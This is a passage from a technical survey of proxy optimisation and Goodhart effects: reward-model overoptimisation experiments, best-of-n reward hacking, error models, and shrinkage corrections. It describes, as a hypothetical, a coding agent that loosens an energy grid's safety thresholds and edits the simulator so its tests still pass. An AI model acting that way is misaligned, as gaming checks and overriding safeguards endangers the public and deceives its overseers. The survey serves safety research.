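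If the error has a heavy tail, a small KL divergence from the base distribution D does not guarantee that the error stays small. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies (rules for choosing outputs) have an arbitrarily high average U at almost no divergence, while their average V stays close to D's. These policies shift a little probability onto outputs with enormous scores. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, giving a probability of one in 100,000 to outputs that score above a million raises the average score by at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003. Training may not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow.

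### Error that depends on the true value

The assumption in these theorems least likely to hold for a learned reward model is that its error is independent of the true value. If the error is independent and light-tailed, V should keep rising. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments had found that optimising small reward models hard eventually lowered V. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the error and the true value are dependent. Features that people dislike may be what gives some outputs a large upward error.

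They give an example where selecting for a high score fails to find actions of high true value, even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased. The true value V is normal with variance 1. The error is zero for actions with V outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with variance 4 for actions inside it. An action can reach a very high score either because its V is very high or because its V is ordinary and its error is large and positive. Large errors are much more common than equally large values of V because the error has a wider spread, so the selected action almost certainly has an ordinary V.

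The average V in this example approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. An ordinary action with V near 1 needs slightly less luck to reach a high score than one with V near 0, and at very high scores this small advantage becomes decisive. Their point still holds, since V stops rising at 1 however hard the agent selects. If the noisy range ran from −2 to −1 instead, the selected action's V would approach −1, well below average, for the same reason.

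El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a more extreme case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a thicker tail for worse actions. The average V of the selected actions then falls without limit. The earlier example of five good actions and five very noisy bad ones worked similarly, although its variances also differed. So random error can do harm when its large values are more common among bad actions, even if it is unbiased and has a fixed variance.

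### Features missing from the proxy

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a noiseless proxy. The state of the world is a list of features, all valued by the designer, so V rises with each one. U covers only some of these features and rises with each one it covers. Resources are limited, so a cost function that rises with every feature must stay below a ceiling. Each feature also has a lower bound.

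If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from U ends up at its lower bound. Suppose a missing feature were still above its bound. The agent could reduce it slightly without lowering U, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that U does cover. That would raise U, so the state could not have been final. This happens even if U doesn't penalise the missing features, because the resources they take up can be used to raise U elsewhere.

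The paper's main example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value V is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy U includes only revenue and engagement, since well-being in particular is very hard to measure. Suppose that all four features start at 4 and cannot fall below 0, so V starts at 16. If the agent first uses the resources left under the limit, revenue and engagement rise to about 5.8 each and V reaches 19.7. After that, the agent can raise U only by cutting diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the other two at 0, and V at 14.1.

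Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then ask when such optimisation makes V arbitrarily low. Their answer uses a condition called compactness, which means roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of V. They prove that this condition is equivalent to the following guarantee. For any target level of V, any such incomplete proxy and any missing feature, V ends at or below the target if the lower bound on that feature is low enough.

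In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections to this condition. The first is that the features' lower bounds may not be low enough for V to fall below its starting value. In his example the two features are happiness x and beauty y, V is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. The proxy is x alone, so the agent ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started at (3, 3), V falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), V rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so the designer can't use it to determine whether optimising the proxy will lower V.

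The second objection is that compactness excludes any V with a lower bound. Suppose we replace x + y with a function of it that ranks states the same way but stays between 0 and 1. The agent takes the same path and damages the same things, but compactness no longer holds. Neth finds this exclusion implausible, since a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest V has at least one missing feature above its lower bound. The agent drives every missing feature to its lower bound, so it then cannot reach the best state. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some missing feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its bound is worse than the starting state. V then ends lower than it started. In his example, Minimal Balance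 holds from either starting point, because the best feasible state has both features at about 3.32. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2), and V falls only from (3, 3).

Actual Balance gives the right result partly because it nearly assumes the conclusion. Once we know that the agent will drive a feature to its minimum, the condition requires only that this be worse than leaving things alone. It is still useful because a designer can apply it to a particular feature without knowing V in full. For the recommender, the designer would ask whether the lowest possible community well-being would be worse than the current state, whatever happened to revenue. Answering this requires only a ranking of states, whereas compactness depends on the numerical scale of V.

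In Neth's example, the best feasible state is worth 6.64, so optimising the proxy instead of V loses about 2.4 from either starting point. Compared with doing nothing, optimising the proxy loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2). Measuring beauty properly would be worthwhile if doing so reduced value by less than 2.4 units.

These results depend on the missing features competing with the measured ones for resources. The assumption that every feature adds to the cost rules out cases where one supports another. If unhappy users left the platform and advertising revenue fell as a result, cutting well-being would free no resources, and an agent that maximised only revenue would preserve some well-being. The results also require that the agent can trade missing features for measured ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent must hold every missing feature constant, and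 the proxy gives the correct value for the others at those levels, every gain in U is an equal gain in V. This constraint would be hard to enforce for features that nobody has listed.

The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes. Neth accepts this limitation and notes that the model does not directly cover every kind of proxy. For instance, a proxy that includes all the right features but weights them wrongly has no missing features for optimisation to reduce.

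### Errors that unlimited data leaves in place

A proxy can be fitted to unlimited data on the right variable and still be wrong at the action the agent chooses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be solved exactly. An action is a number t between 0 and 1, such as the dose of a drug. Its true value V(t) rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of 1 at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has infinitely many noiseless observations, with t drawn uniformly from that range, and fits a straight line through the origin, U(t) = βt.

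Fitting the line by least squares gives a slope of β = (1 + t₀)/2. This slope is always positive, so argmax picks t = 1, where the estimate U is (1 + t₀)/2 but the true value V is 0. If the peak t₀ is at 0.99, U is 0.995 for this action, while a random action has an average true value of 0.5.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The mean squared error is (1 − t₀)(3 + t₀)/12, or about 0.003 with the peak at 0.99, so a typical error is around 0.06. Sample splitting removes the bias caused by noise, but it doesn't help here because two infinite samples give the same line. Random assignment of t ensures that no hidden cause distorts the data, but a straight line still can't fit a function that rises and then falls. The large errors all lie in the last 1% of the range, which is where argmax selects its point.

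The construction depends on the analyst's model family not containing the truth. A model that could bend at t₀ would fit these data perfectly. But in practice, flexible models need regularisation, a preference for simpler fits that keeps them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues report a second construction in which the model family does contain the truth and regularisation alone causes a large bias. They acknowledge that a drop from the best value to zero over a tiny change in t is unlikely in practice, but argue that problems with many variables leave more room for such errors, even without a sudden drop.

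Their simulation supports this argument. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A standard method that uses a fitted model to judge its own recommendations still reported gains of around 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Those published gains could still be real. According to Bastani and colleagues, one of the research teams responded to the criticism with new estimates that do not rely on a fitted model and do establish gains.

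In the one-dimensional example, some of the randomly chosen values of t are close to 1, and their outcomes are close to 0. An analyst who looked only at those outcomes would see that the recommendation was bad. These observations have little effect on the fitted line because they make up so little of the data. With many variables, an analyst may have few or no observations near the recommended action, which makes direct checking much noisier.

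### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a reward has too many possible flaws for a designer to fix each one as it appears when the agent is sufficiently capable. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

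In the formal model, V and U assign a value to each outcome, regardless of how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes U before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly which policies lead to which outcomes and chooses the policy with the highest expected U.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by reference to two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about its environment or about V, and achieves little, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies still. The best average V it can reach is the starting level. The second understands its environment but maximises an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange the world into something with almost no value. A catastrophe is an average V below some threshold between these two levels, so in this model only a capable agent can cause one.

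Their main theorem bounds the mutual information I(V; U), the number of bits that the proxy conveys about the true utility. Let a be the catastrophe threshold, and let b be the average V from maximising the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that an agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

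I(V; U) ≥ (1/p) · [a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))]

The bracketed term is roughly what it takes to specify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs a list of about a million safe outcomes so that the agent finds one it can reach before it turns to an unsafe one.

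Whether the bound is impractically large depends on the numbers. With a = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, it comes to about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not much data. Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures by supposing that one outcome, a complete record of future observations, might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the bracket to be that large, safe outcomes must be extremely rare, about one in 2 to the power of eight trillion for each terabyte. Safe outcomes may be that rare if most outcomes are meaningless noise, but this is an estimate about the world and does not follow from the theorem.

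The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are related, and anyone who learns that a designer dislikes one blackout can guess about the next. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which known groups of outcomes share a value and the agent generalises perfectly within each group. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. If an agent could reach some group half the time, the bound in the example above would fall from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than five.

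Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case they analyse, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, so p stays as small as before. This seems reasonable for groups of nearly identical records, but less so for a broad group such as "the lights stay on", which an agent could usually achieve even if many ways of doing so were blocked. The result therefore depends heavily on how widely human values generalise, and Marklund and colleagues leave fuller forms of generalisation to future work.

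The theorem also assumes that V is independent of which outcomes are attainable. This excludes information a designer might have, such as that states close to the present are both reachable and tolerable. The theorem covers only a proxy fixed in advance, so it does not apply to an agent that keeps asking questions and revising U as it learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest this approach as one way to reduce the risk.

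Limiting the agent's capability is another suggested remedy, and some limited optimisation can provably beat the starting level. The agent maximises λ times the expected value of the proxy U, minus its KL divergence from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, so a small λ keeps it close to that mixture. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, raises the average true value V above the starting level. The only other requirements are that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that there is some chance the starting policies differ in true value.

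The proof uses a proxy U that is a scaled-down copy of V plus normally distributed noise. As λ rises from zero, the agent shifts probability towards the starting policies with higher U. Because the noise is independent of V, these policies also have higher V on average, so average V must rise at first. The theorem doesn't show how large this gain is or at what λ it disappears. It also doesn't cover every proxy, since one that ranked the starting policies in the wrong order would lower average V from the start.

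## Measured effects in learned reward models

The harm argmax does depends on the errors in the scores, and nobody can specify a learned reward model's errors in advance. Researchers have instead optimised increasingly hard against such models and measured the true value of the outputs. The results range from steady gains over thousands of samples to losses that begin with the second sample.

### How comparisons become a score

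To fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, researchers usually give a language model an extra output for the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links scores to judgements:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible.

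Suppose raters prefer a to b in three comparisons out of four. The best-fitting gap between the scores of a and b is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap is the same if raters prefer a in 75 comparisons out of 100, but the standard error falls from about 1.15 to 0.23. The scores don't reflect this difference. A neural network rarely sees the same pair twice and has to generalise from other pairs, which makes its uncertainty harder to calculate, but it still returns only a point estimate.

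### The gold-model experiments

Measuring V with human judges at every stage of optimisation would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of V. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels.

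They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-n, which draws n responses from the model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model depends only on n. Let u be the fraction of the model's responses that score below a given response. A single draw has density 1 in u, and the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected responses, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n tested.

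With d for the square root of the divergence, and the gold score set to 0 for the original model, these curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope is zero, and returns to 0 at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at e (about 2.7) times that distance. If a best-of-n curve peaked at a divergence of 4, it would peak at n ≈ 150, but the gains would not disappear until n ≈ 24 million. Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way, because its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

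Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data would be. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small.

Larger proxies did better. The coefficient β, which controls the decline, fell smoothly as parameter count grew, and in reinforcement learning α could stay the same for every size. More data also helped, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but one pass through four times as many comparisons gave a much higher score.

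The size of the model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding rests on two policy sizes. It also cites a study of direct alignment, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that study, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

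Collecting fresh judgements during training should delay the decline. If k rounds of retraining each cover an equal share of the distance, and the coefficients stay constant, the formula for reinforcement learning has an extra term, βd ln k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining on updated feedback slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

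The gold model only stands in for human judgement, so the experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model and miss the gold model's own errors. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, as ranked by a small proxy, was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer, a sponge. *RePO* (2025) fitted the same kind of curve using GPT-4's verdicts instead of a gold score, which suggests that the shape does not depend on one particular judge, but GPT-4's verdicts are not human judgements either. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

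### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined the effect of the amount of training data using larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

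This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve of this form explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sets, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The two logarithmic forms therefore fit this proxy about equally well, but √(ln M) fit the larger proxies better. The pattern held when added noise changed a third of the labels.

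They also derive the formula from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true value. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent has no information about the rest. On average, then, it can do no better than the best of 2M normal draws, which the earlier bound on the highest of n draws limits to about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. This limit is about 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

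The derivation fits the experiment loosely. Real reward models can score responses outside their training data, as these proxies did on the new prompts, whereas in the simple model a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. The bound also explains why gains stop, but not why V would fall once the agent passes the peak.

### Answers that can be checked

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so V can be measured directly. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. With four recent reward models, average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192. Between n = 32 and n = 8,192, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5% with the best of the four, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and from 31.5%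 to 34.3% with the weakest.

The averages include a group of cases where selecting from more responses lowered accuracy. In these cases, which Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy under a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters peaked at 16.3% at n = 256 and fell to 3.7% at n = 8,192. Part of this fall is expected, because they chose these cases for showing it. At n = 8,192, most draws also include the top-scoring response in the pool of 10,000, so one response that happens to be wrong can decide the result for a whole problem.

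To explain the different outcomes, they treat the scores of correct and incorrect responses as two normal distributions. The top-scoring response tends to come from the group with the higher mean when n is small, and from the group with the wider spread when n is large, because the highest of n draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Four patterns are therefore possible as n grows, depending on which group has the higher mean and which has the wider spread. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) had already distinguished these four patterns. The shares in the table come from Yano and colleagues' counts.

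| Accuracy as n grows | Higher mean score | Wider spread of scores | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Correct | Correct | 18% |
| Rises, then falls | Correct | Incorrect | 71% |
| Falls, then rises | Incorrect | Correct | 1% |
| Falls throughout | Incorrect | Incorrect | 10% |

By this count most cases should eventually get worse, yet the averages kept rising, probably because the decline may not begin until n is very large. The two groups' highest scores are equal when √(2 ln n) equals the gap between their means divided by the difference between their standard deviations. For one reward model, RAMO, on grade-school mathematics, the means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations by 0.48, which gives n ≈ 22. For the small Skywork model on harder problems answered by Pythia-12B, the incorrect responses again have the wider spread, but only slightly, so the highest scores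 don't become equal until n exceeds 10²⁰. These figures are rough because they pool many problems and assume normal scores.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covered more reward models with far fewer responses, testing 13 models on five tasks with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the responses in the top eighth by score were worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy. The losses were 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B, so size alone did not prevent them.

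In a separate test on 500 mathematics problems, with 256 answers each, they varied the input to a reward model called Tulu-3 8B. With the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and did not fall significantly afterwards. With the answer alone, it peaked at n = 4 and then fell 6.0 points by n = 256. The significant fall disappeared when they kept the usual format and only masked the question, so the change of format may have contributed as much as the loss of information.

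A rising curve gives little evidence about values of n beyond those tested. The chance that the best of n responses comes from the top fraction δ of scores is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. If a reward model erred only on the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 responses, a test with n = 32 would select one of them 0.3% of the time, while a system using n = 8,192 would do so 56% of the time.

These recent results are more favourable to argmax than Gao and colleagues' curves, but they come from experiments with newer reward models and tasks that have definite answers, where V is correctness rather than another model's score. No experiment here changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

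### Separating random from systematic error

The proxy's own score rose roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap between that line's slope and α comes from regressional error (selection for noise), and that most of β comes from extremal error (the proxy failing on unfamiliar inputs).

A calculation supports part of this. The expected highest of n normal draws stays between 1.28 and 1.36 times d for every n from 2 to a million. If the error were normal and independent of V, the gold score would rise almost linearly with d, and noise would only reduce the slope. Something else must cause the bend, but it could still be random error that has heavy tails or is larger for worse responses. A falling curve alone therefore does not show that the error is systematic. Gao and colleagues allow for this by noting that the noise may break their assumptions.

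Training the same reward model several times gives more direct evidence. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that when ten models were trained under identical conditions, their scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Some of this variation is harmless, because one model may score everything higher than another. Subtracting a worse response's score from a better one's removes such offsets. The variance of this difference averaged 2.37 on chat prompts but only 0.09 on reasoning prompts. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also reports that ten models built on Gemma-2B-IT differed by more than constant offsets.

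Let Ū be the average score over many such training runs. The error of the response that one model picks then splits into two parts:

U(a*) − V(a*) = [U(a*) − Ū(a*)] + [Ū(a*) − V(a*)]

The first bracket is error peculiar to one run, and further runs will expose it. The second is error that all the runs share.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows that "another run" can mean different things. The study used 25 reward models that differed in the random seed for fine-tuning, the final stage of training on comparisons, and in some cases also in the seed for pretraining, the much longer stage before it. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data and diverged on unfamiliar data. When one model picked the best of n responses, models from the same pretraining run also overestimated the winner. A designer who repeated only the fine-tuning would therefore mistake some of the random error for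 agreement. (Later methods use such disagreement to penalise doubtful responses.)

Using more seeds cannot reveal an error that comes from the comparisons themselves, such as the credit given to a spurious feature in Gans's example. Measuring the second bracket requires V or a stand-in for it, and a gold model can serve as that stand-in only for errors it does not share.

### Small changes to the scores

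Another way to isolate random error is to disturb a trained reward model slightly and see which choices change. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) did this by quantising eight reward models from 16 bits per parameter to 4. Quantisation stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, and is unrelated to quantilization.

One model with about a billion parameters scored 88.41% on a standard test of 2,985 comparisons before the change and 88.38% after it. Its verdict changed on 119 of the comparisons, but the scores stayed nearly equal because 60 verdicts changed for the worse and 59 for the better.

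The effect on which response scored highest was much larger. Given the same 64 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, the two versions chose different responses on 50.3% of the problems. Excluding problems where several responses tied for the top score, the figure was 34.5%. The final answer differed on only 4.5% of problems, because most of the newly chosen responses reached the same answer in a different way. Across six pairings of a model and a quantisation method, the chosen response changed on 14.6% to 65.7% of problems and the final answer on 2.6% to 9.6%.

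A simple noise model describes most of the effect of quantisation. If the gap between two scores is m, and quantisation adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to it, the verdict flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ). That is 16% for a gap of one σ and 2% for a gap of two. In every setting tested for models that output a single score, at least 89% of the flips occurred at gaps below two σ, although the formula predicted somewhat more flips than occurred. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses is so sensitive to this noise because the top few scores are often close together.

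Changing which of several nearly equal candidates ranks first usually has little effect on accuracy. Only four of 24 comparisons of final accuracy showed a clear difference, and none of those differences exceeded about one percentage point. The harm was clearer when Shewale and colleagues gave the models one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. Under the crudest quantisation method, four models with fewer than 8 billion parameters switched to a wrong solution 146 times and to the correct one 54 times, while a model with 8 billion was unaffected. A different method made one family of models more likely to choose a wrong solution and another family less likely.

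## Maximising the average over possible utility functions

Random error does less damage when the agent knows how noisy each score is and discounts it accordingly. As before, with a normal prior of mean m and standard deviation τ, the average true value behind a score U with normal noise of standard deviation σ is

m + k(U − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

σ, and therefore k, can now vary between actions. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the prior mean. It pulls noisier scores more strongly. The corrected score is the mean of the posterior, the agent's probability distribution over V given the evidence.

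In the ten-action example, with five reliable good actions and five noisy bad ones, suppose the agent's prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 20. A score of 80 with noise of 100 has a k of 0.038 and shrinks to about 3. A score of 12 with noise of 2 has a k of 0.99 and shrinks only to 11.9. The noisy action would need a score of about 309 to match the reliable one. With shrunken scores, argmax picks a bad action about 0.3% of the time instead of 90%, and the average true value of its choice rises from −17 to 9.9.

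These gains depend on knowing how large the noise is. An agent that estimated the bad actions' noise at 50 instead of 100 would still pick one of them about 53% of the time and would average about −6, slightly worse than a random pick. If it estimated the noise at 20, it would pick a bad action 86% of the time. Yudkowsky's earlier warning also applies, since a wide enough search will find cases where the prior or the noise estimates are badly wrong.

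Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, adds that a correction changes the agent's choice only if it differs between actions. He says he has no great ideas for estimating those differences. Disagreement between separately trained reward models could provide an estimate, but it would miss any error the models share.

The prior also has to be chosen or estimated. Gelman remarks in *The optimizer's curse* that his paper and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior along with the true values. In the simplest case, the variance of the scores across many options is τ² + σ². If that variance is 500 and the noise variance σ² is 100, then τ² is about 400 and k is 0.8. This works only if there are many options and they are similar enough to share a prior.

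### Why a correct posterior mean does not disappoint

Shrinkage with the right prior removes the optimizer's curse completely, even when the distributions are not normal. To prove this, let X be everything the agent has observed, including all the scores, and let s(a) = E[V(a) | X] be the posterior mean for action a.

1. The agent's choice a* depends only on X. Once X is fixed, a* is one particular action, so E[V(a*) | X] = s(a*).
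2. Average both sides over everything the agent might have observed. This gives E[V(a*)] = E[s(a*)].
3. The expected disappointment, E[s(a*) − V(a*)], is therefore zero.

An unbiased score has no such protection. The posterior mean does, because it already takes account of the scores that led to the choice.

The proof does not depend on a* having the highest posterior mean. An agent that picked an action at random, or picked the one with the lowest posterior mean, would also get what it expected on average. Argmax is still the best rule here because, for every X, it takes the action with the highest expected true value given X, so no other rule using the same evidence can do better on average.

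A correct forecast also improves comparisons with options outside the list. In the earlier example, an agent with ten noisy actions rejected a safe alternative worth 1.5 about 79% of the time, usually wrongly. With τ = σ = 1, shrinkage halves every score, so the agent rejects the safe alternative only when the top raw score exceeds 3. That happens about 16% of the time, and in those cases the noisy action has the higher expected value.

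Bidders at an auction need a further correction. The tutorial *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner’s Curse* calls a bid equal to the posterior mean naive, because the bidder has seen only one estimate of the item. Winning reveals that everyone else's estimate was lower, which is new evidence that the item is worth less than the bidder thought. The agent in the proof has already seen all the scores, so it gains no new information from learning which one is highest.

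However, the theorem holds only on average over true values that follow the prior. It doesn't guarantee anything for one fixed set of true values, or for a prior that the world does not follow. In the ten-action example, some disappointment remains, because the winning shrunken score averages about 12.2 while the action behind it is worth 9.9. The five good actions are all worth exactly 10, but the prior treats differences of 20 between actions as ordinary, so the agent mistakes nearly all of the luckiest good action's positive error for real value.

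### One averaged function

So far the agent has been uncertain about the value of each action separately. It can instead be uncertain about which utility function is the right one. Suppose it gives probability pᵢ to each candidate function Vᵢ. The expected utility of an action a is then

p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + … = Ū(a)

The right-hand side is a single function, Ū, so if the probabilities stay fixed, an agent that is uncertain among a thousand utility functions behaves exactly like one that is certain of Ū. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) likewise state in *The Off-Switch Game* that, for agents that act over many steps, replacing a distribution over reward functions with its average leaves behaviour unchanged, provided the agent can learn nothing more about the reward.

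Averaging can still correct a mistake. In Gans's three-answer example, the proxy rewards a spurious feature and puts answer C just ahead of answer A. Suppose the agent gives probability p to the proxy and the rest to V, which doesn't reward the feature. A's average score is 0.62p + 0.9(1 − p) and C's is 0.64p + 0.4(1 − p). C scores higher only if p exceeds about 0.96, so giving V a 4% probability is enough to make the agent choose A, the best answer. This is because C leads A by only 0.02 under the proxy but trails it by 0.5 under V.

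Uncertainty can therefore change what an expected-utility maximiser does either by changing the averaged scores or by making information worth gathering. If it does neither, the agent maximises a more complicated proxy, and everything in the earlier sections applies to it.

### The scales of rival functions

Averaging utility functions requires a common scale, which preferences do not determine. Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning* that multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves all preferences between policies unchanged. Adding a constant to one utility function does not affect which action has the highest average, since it raises the average for every action equally. But multiplying one function by a positive number changes its weight in the average, which can change which action is best.

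Suppose the utility function V₁ has probability 0.6 and assigns 1 to action x and 0 to action y, while V₂ has probability 0.4 and assigns 0 to x and 1 to y. The average favours x by 0.6 to 0.4. If we multiply V₂ by 10, it still expresses the same preferences, but the average now favours y by 4 to 0.6. Multiplying a utility function by 10 has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its odds by 10, so a prior over utility functions means little until somebody has fixed their scales.

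The Bradley–Terry model fixes a scale, since a given gap between two responses' rewards always means the same chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring one. But the gap measures how consistently raters prefer that response, not how much better it is. If raters agree perfectly about a trivial spelling difference but are divided over dangerous medical advice, the gap will be larger for the spelling.

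*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) examines when averaging goes wrong, starting with a case where it works. A robot moves along a row with a square L at one end, a square R at the other and an empty square between them. One candidate utility function gives a reward of 1 for each turn spent at L, and the other gives 1 for each turn at R. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and can learn nothing more, so it goes to L and stays there. Its expected reward is 0.501 per turn, whereas splitting its time between the ends would give slightly less than 0.5 because of the turns lost in the middle. Staying at L is therefore the better choice, even though ignoring the other function over a difference of 0.2 percentage points looks like a bad case of Goodhart's law. A supporter of R who didn't know in advance which function would be more probable would also have agreed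 to maximise the average.

Armstrong argues that people expect such behaviour to end badly because they know things about their own values that the example leaves out. One is that what they want may be hard to achieve. An agent might assign probability 0.9 to a utility function that counts flourishing lives and 0.1 to one that reads a counter labelled "flourishing lives". If its whole budget could add 1 to the first or 100 to the second, it will spend everything on the counter, because the expected gain is 10 rather than 0.9. With many candidate functions, the agent will focus on those that are easy to optimise and not too improbable. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse.

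His remedy is to rescale all the functions, for example so that each runs from 0 to 1 over what the agent can achieve. In the counter example, flourishing lives would then win by 0.9 to 0.1. He says that rescaling removes this problem entirely, although every standard method introduces small distortions of its own. The distortions may not always be small. Rescaling stretches a candidate function under which hardly anything matters to the same range as one under which a great deal does. The designer also has to know what range of values the agent could achieve on each function, which is hard to work out for a very capable agent.

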